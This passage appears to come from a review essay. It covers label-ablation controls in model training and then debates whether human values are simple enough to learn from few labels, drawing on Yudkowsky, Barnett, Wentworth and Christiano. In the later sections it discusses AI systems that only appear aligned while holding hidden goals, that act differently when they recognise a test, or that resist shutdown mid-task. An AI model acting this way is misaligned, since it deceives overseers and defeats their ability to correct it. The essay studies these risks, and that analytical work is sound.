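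Labels that carry no information can still change a model's behaviour, as the random-reward experiments showed. In prompts, the effect depends on which uninformative labels the experimenter uses. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight animal descriptions with labels and asked them to label a new one "cat" or "dog". When the examples had mixed labels, Qwen3-8B labelled 86 percent of the dogs correctly. When every example was labelled "cat", it labelled none of them correctly. Nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex" also made the models give nonsense answers.

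Constant labels are a poor control in prompts, and a small random set can come close to being constant. Eight coin tosses produce at least seven identical labels about 7 percent of the time. Shuffling the real labels avoids this by keeping the original number of each. Random labels can also match the real ones by chance. In about 3 percent of draws, at least 60 of 100 coin-toss labels will match, so a team needs several draws. It should also report the starting model's score before training, because the random-label score includes whatever the model learned about format. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that shuffling the labels in audio tasks had no effect on how well models followed the required format.

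The extra runs usually cost much less than the labels. Shuffling or reversing existing labels requires no new annotation, and a program can apply an arbitrary rule. Wang, Verma and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 labels cost $10,000, repeating the training on them might cost $10 or less. Reinforcement learning costs much more because the model has to write many answers.

Bornschein and colleagues did 2,400 fine-tuning runs on small Qwen3 models for a supplementary check. In their main experiments, testing often took half to two thirds of the running time, so a team can save money by testing only finished models. Running the controls on a smaller model is cheaper still, but the results may not carry over because a smaller model has a different prior.

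### Personal preferences as test targets

When people disagree about an objective, their preferences provide arbitrary targets that occur naturally. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about which of two answers is better. A system that ignores who is asking must be right for one of them and wrong for the other, so it averages exactly 50 percent across all the pairs they disagree on. Pretraining cannot raise that score unless the system learns something about Ana or Ben. Ana's and Ben's preferences are probably about equally complex.

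The matching control swaps labels between people. A team trains one model on Ana's choices and another on Ben's, then tests both on new choices by Ana. If the models do equally well, any improvement came from what Ana and Ben share.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that record who gave each label. Its reward model combines a part shared by everyone with an adjustment for each person. On both datasets, a person's own reward function predicted their choices no better than the reward function of another person chosen at random.

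They also tried adapting the model to 60 new people in Community Alignment, using 5 to 50 comparisons from each. Five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points, and larger numbers made no difference. The shared part alone beat the original reward model by about 3 points. A curve of accuracy against the number of personal labels would therefore be high and nearly flat, and someone could misread it as evidence that personal preferences are easy to learn.

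The researchers ran two sensitivity checks. In the first, they invented 60 users with known tastes, who had opposite preferences on 37 percent of the pairs. A user's own reward function was about 40 points more accurate than another user's. In the second, they planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent with the same number of labels per person. The method can therefore find strong personal preferences when they are present in a suitable form.

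The real preferences may be weaker, or the people may differ mainly because their choices are inconsistent. The starting model may also be a cause. Eldagla and colleagues kept its internal representations fixed. Those representations came from a reward model trained on other preference data, and that training may have weakened the relevant differences, as Galatolo and Beloucif found on PRISM. The planted preference was built into the representations, so it cannot show whether they had retained the real preferences.

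*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that the wider evidence on personalisation conflicts. In *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy rose from 59.8 percent with one comparison per user to 72.7 with three, and was 72.5 with four. Three comparisons may be enough to learn something useful about a person, but those scores alone do not show how much of what is learned is specific to that person. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), giving each user another user's fitted parameters or example preferences changed the results by at most 0.0008 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with a reference text, so the methods made almost no use of the personal information on that test.

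Existing datasets may therefore contain too little stable disagreement for this purpose. A team could collect better data by asking people to judge the same pairs twice, some weeks apart, and keeping the pairs on which two people disagree both times. The team would then know, before cutting the number of labels, that there was a personal difference to learn.

### The smallest set of runs to report

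A paper that only recommends a label budget needs the real-label runs, a sensitivity check and an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. A paper that uses a flat curve to argue that an objective is simple, or needs little human input, should report at least the following:

- the real labels at the smallest and largest budgets;
- shuffled labels at the smallest budget;
- a reversed or arbitrary target at both budgets;
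- the starting model without further training, under the best available prompt;
- a system known to be worse by about as much as would matter in practice.

With three repetitions of each training condition, this comes to 15 training runs. Three repetitions is the minimum, and detecting small differences will take more. If the test items were public before the starting model's pretraining ended, the finished models should also be tested on new items. A claim about more than one model requires repeating the runs on a model from another family, preferably one with different pretraining data.

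## Arguments from few labels to simple human values

Writers on AI safety have argued since the 2000s about how much information it takes to specify what people value. Flat label-ablation curves seem relevant because if a language model needs only a few labels to give answers people approve of, human values may be simpler than pessimists feared. But "simple" could mean that values have a short description, that they are easy to point out to a model trained on a lot of human writing, or that a system can easily come to act on them, and evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

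### The case that values are complex

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known case that human values are complex. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. He concludes that losing a single component of human values can destroy almost all the value of the future, though not every omission would.

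In *Complexity of value* (2016), Yudkowsky argues that human values include many things that don't follow from one another, such as knowledge, friendship, freedom and adventure, and that no simple principle, such as maximising happiness, captures them all. He also argues that these values are fragile, so an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of them might produce none of the value instead of 95 percent of it.

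The argument against a simple principle rests partly on counting. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can have a description at least ten bytes shorter, so a definition chosen at random almost certainly couldn't be shortened that much. But human values are not a random string, because evolution and culture produced them. The count gives a reason to doubt any proposed simplification, though Yudkowsky accepts that no single demonstration refutes all such proposals.

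The thesis concerns an AI that must work without any further information from people once its designers finish it. A pretrained language model has already absorbed a huge amount of information from people, so a curve that is flat because of a helpful prior is compatible with the whole thesis. A flat curve would count against the thesis only if it were flat because the target is simple, and we can't tell from scores on ordinary prompts which explanation is right. Yudkowsky had recommended detailed learning from human values in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

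Yudkowsky was sceptical about learning from labelled examples alone. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that more intelligent machines then treat human happiness as a reward. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky recalls objecting that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised happiness well enough. A test on ordinary photographs couldn't settle this, because a machine that had learned to detect happiness and one that had learned the shape of a smile could get the same high score with any number of labels.

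### What language models changed

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguishes understanding human values, which a system could do while lying or staying silent, from value identification, which means giving people a usable function that rates outcomes as good or bad. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 also cares about good outcomes, which he treats as a separate matter.

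Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand people. He claims that MIRI also expected value identification to be hard, and that GPT-4 already does it almost as well as an average person. Developers could soon ask a model to rate outcomes and use its ratings as an objective. On this view, the complexity of value shows only that developers should have machines learn values instead of writing them out by hand.

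One commenter summarised the argument as a very short program that queries GPT about what is good, and Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. His argument requires values to have low conditional complexity, meaning that few bits are needed to specify them given a model, however long their full description is. He therefore needs a flat curve to be explained by a helpful prior.

A critic replied that a program can be just as short if it dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers, and nobody thinks that would solve much. Another commenter answered that a stranger on the phone lacks the context and is too slow to consult about every decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the system.

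Scores on ordinary prompts can support Barnett's main claim fairly well, because his standard is the judgement of an ordinary person. The test would need new dilemmas and a sensitivity check. Such scores are weaker support for using the ratings as an objective, because a powerful system would search for whatever gets the highest rating. A model that misjudges one outcome in 1,000 would do very well on an ordinary test, but a search through a million outcomes would include about 1,000 misjudged ones, and the top-rated outcome could easily be among them.

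Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than a human's. He also points out that Yudkowsky's earlier essay on wishes described the problem as capturing a person's judgements. This is a good reply to the historical question, but it is less helpful to an engineer, since a search could exploit the mistakes in a person's ratings too.

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues more broadly from progress since 2014, when nobody knew how to write a concept like happiness in computer code. Developers can now describe the conduct they want in English and train a model to follow the description. The post cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It doesn't call the problem solved, because users can still trick models into misbehaving and models don't yet behave well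 in enough situations. It also describes current models as the easiest case, since they have to stay aligned only until their short memory resets.

The post also describes a model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and treats this as a sign that values generalise in language models much as they do in people. That may be right, but the result also means narrow training can bring out bad values. A few labels could therefore be enough to produce good conduct even if good conduct is not especially simple.

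### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. He says he has never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of values matters because developers have to get something large and detailed into the AI's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit. He compares progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but they don't make it much more likely to work.

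Another commenter explained why prediction should be easier. A system with false beliefs about psychology or physics will fail at many tasks, so training corrects those beliefs. Wrong preferences needn't cause such failures. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi could do everything its trainers asked because it expected this to help it later, and training would create no pressure to change that preference.

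Defenders of current methods reply that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad conduct as directly as they penalise false statements, and can avoid training in conditions that would favour a hidden long-term plan. One defender asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't act on them, since for a language model, predicting a helpful answer is nearly the same as giving one.

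Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had misread him. He said he had never claimed that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, and he agreed that a good value function would not make an AI care about it. But he maintained that MIRI had once presented both specification and motivation as hard, so progress on specification should still count.

A further comment in the same discussion shows how progress on specification might not help with motivation. A better model of the world makes every goal easier to point to, including the wrong ones. Let h be the goal of acting on human values and g a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. Let L(h) and L(g) be the number of bits needed to specify each goal given the model. With a prior that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit, the odds after training are

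P(h | labels) / P(g | labels) = 2^(L(g) − L(h))

The labels cancel out because both goals fit them equally well. Suppose pretraining reduces L(h) from 10,000 bits to 30 and L(g) from 9,990 to 20. Human values are now far easier to specify, but the odds still favour g by 1,024 to 1. These numbers are invented, and the advantage could just as well go to h. Also, nobody has shown that neural networks acquire goals according to such a prior.

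A flat curve would support the optimists' conclusion about motivation only if it meant that the prior favours caring about human values over merely appearing to. Scores on ordinary prompts can't show this, because systems with either goal would give the same answers. The same problem arises with the preferences that Armstrong and Mindermann proved unidentifiable from behaviour. For the same reason, good scores are no evidence for the pessimists' view that the model doesn't care about human values.

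### Alignment by default

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how knowledge of human values could become motivation without a special method. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but someone would still have to work out which molecules made up trees. Neural networks trained to predict often make this easy, because a single neuron or direction in their internal activity responds to trees. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information useful for predicting things far away and leaves out local detail.

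He thinks human values may be a property of people in roughly the way that branching patterns are a property of trees. He gives a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent values in a simple way. A model that is then trained on human feedback could score well by using this representation.

Because feedback contains human mistakes, a system might learn to predict what raters will approve of, including their mistakes, instead of learning what people value. Wentworth's hopeful case needs feedback good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal exactly how raters choose. He gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance if the simple representation exists, and gives the whole path about a 10 percent chance in the short term. He expects the main failure to be that developers unintentionally select a system for looking aligned.

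His account implies, oddly, that a label-ablation curve could show the system getting worse with more labels. In an invented example, raters share a bias that makes them prefer the worse answer in 2 percent of pairs. They are also randomly careless, so their choices match their own standard only 71 percent of the time. The prior favours human values over the raters' biased standard by 20 bits.

Only the 2 percent of pairs can tell the two apart. Each of them provides on average

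(0.71 − 0.29) × log₂(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 0.54 bits

of evidence for the biased standard. A learner that picks whichever has more support would behave as follows:

| Labels | Average evidence for the biased standard | What the system learns | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 bit | Human values | 70.2% |
| 1,000 | 11 bits | Human values | 70.2% |
| 10,000 | 109 bits | The biased standard | 71.0% |

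At about 1,800 labels, the system switches from human values to the raters' bias. The curve is almost flat, and its small rise comes from this switch.

Alignment by default therefore requires a prior in which values are simpler than a detailed model of the raters. Tests on ordinary prompts could show that the system has learned something close to human values, but not whether it has learned the values themselves or a model of the raters. A better test would use cases where raters are known to make mistakes, such as persuasive answers with errors that only an expert would find. If a system trained on ordinary raters' labels agreed with the experts in these cases, that would be good evidence for Wentworth's account.

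### Is staying correctable a simpler target?

Paul Christiano suggests that developers may not need to specify human values. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he describes an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of someone's preferences to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want the AI to lie to them. Christiano thinks judging whether a plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than devising the deception.

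He also argues that an AI's initial idea of its overseer's preferences need not be exact. An AI whose idea is slightly wrong can still work out that the overseer would want the error corrected. If it acts on this, small errors shrink over time. By contrast, he says, if an AI accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals, a slight difference in those goals could make the AI and its overseer adversaries.

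Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that a principle learned from a few examples might have extreme consequences when a much more intelligent system reconsiders it. Christiano doubts this would happen because he expects the principle to shape how the system reasons, rather than be a rule the system examines. But he grants that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations and would need other protection there.

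*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* questions the idea that small errors correct themselves. According to the post, nothing in the original version of corrigibility makes an imperfectly corrigible AI more corrigible. The advantage is that engineers get repeated chances to improve the AI's other properties. On that reading, corrigibility itself has to be right from the start.

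In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept part of the case for a smaller target. An AI could in theory aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, so nobody would have to list every human desire. But they think current training methods are too crude for this, and that it would be hard to keep an AI willing to let people modify it as it became more capable.

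Christiano's argument depends most on the simple-target explanation. But a simple target can still need labels if the prior doesn't favour it, as with the poems about the sun. In the discussion of Barnett's post, a critic claimed that corrigibility is missing from the training data because people don't have that value. Another commenter replied that people often talk about following instructions and accepting correction. An arbitrary-target control could test whether corrigibility is simple for a given model.

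Such evidence is scarce. Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, but essentially no benchmarks or training runs have tested the proposal, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Harms. Ordinary prompts would be a poor test, since a model that agrees to shut down when nothing is at stake may not agree when shutdown would stop it from finishing a task.

### Rare and high-stakes cases

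Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a system handles all such situations badly. This lowers its average score by only 0.01 percentage points. A random test of 1,000 situations has a 90 percent chance of containing no dangerous ones, and a training set of 100 labels has a 99 percent chance of containing none. Even 10,000 random labels would miss them 37 percent of the time.

The learning guarantees have the same gap, since the errors allowed by a 5 percent limit could include every dangerous situation. For a target with prior probability 1/8, lowering the error limit to one in 10,000 raises the number of labels required for the guarantee from about 102 to about 51,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that a finished system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a team would need about 30,000 random tests without a failure.

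A team can shorten this by writing dangerous cases on purpose. Consistently good results on varied new cases would strengthen Barnett's claim about specification much more than a higher average on ordinary ones. They would be weaker evidence about motivation if the system could tell it was being tested. Also, no one can write test cases for options that only a much more capable system would think of.

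Yudkowsky expects moral behaviour to generalise poorly to such options. In his 2016 article, he argues that reasoning about facts has a simple core, so skill at some factual questions extends to very different ones, whereas values have no such core. If he is right, good answers to a varied set of moral problems are only weak evidence that the answer to an unfamiliar one will be good. The generalisation described in *Alignment is proven tractable* is some evidence against this, at least for language models in situations that resemble those in human writing.

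The two sides also disagree about how much one failure matters. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, and that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values could leave nothing people would want. They don't think an AI with every human value except the love of novelty is realistic, since engineers skilled enough to build it could probably have included that value too. If Christiano is right that a system can remain correctable despite small errors, people could find and fix many rare failures after deployment. A good average score would then be more reassuring than for a system whose first serious mistake was irreversible.
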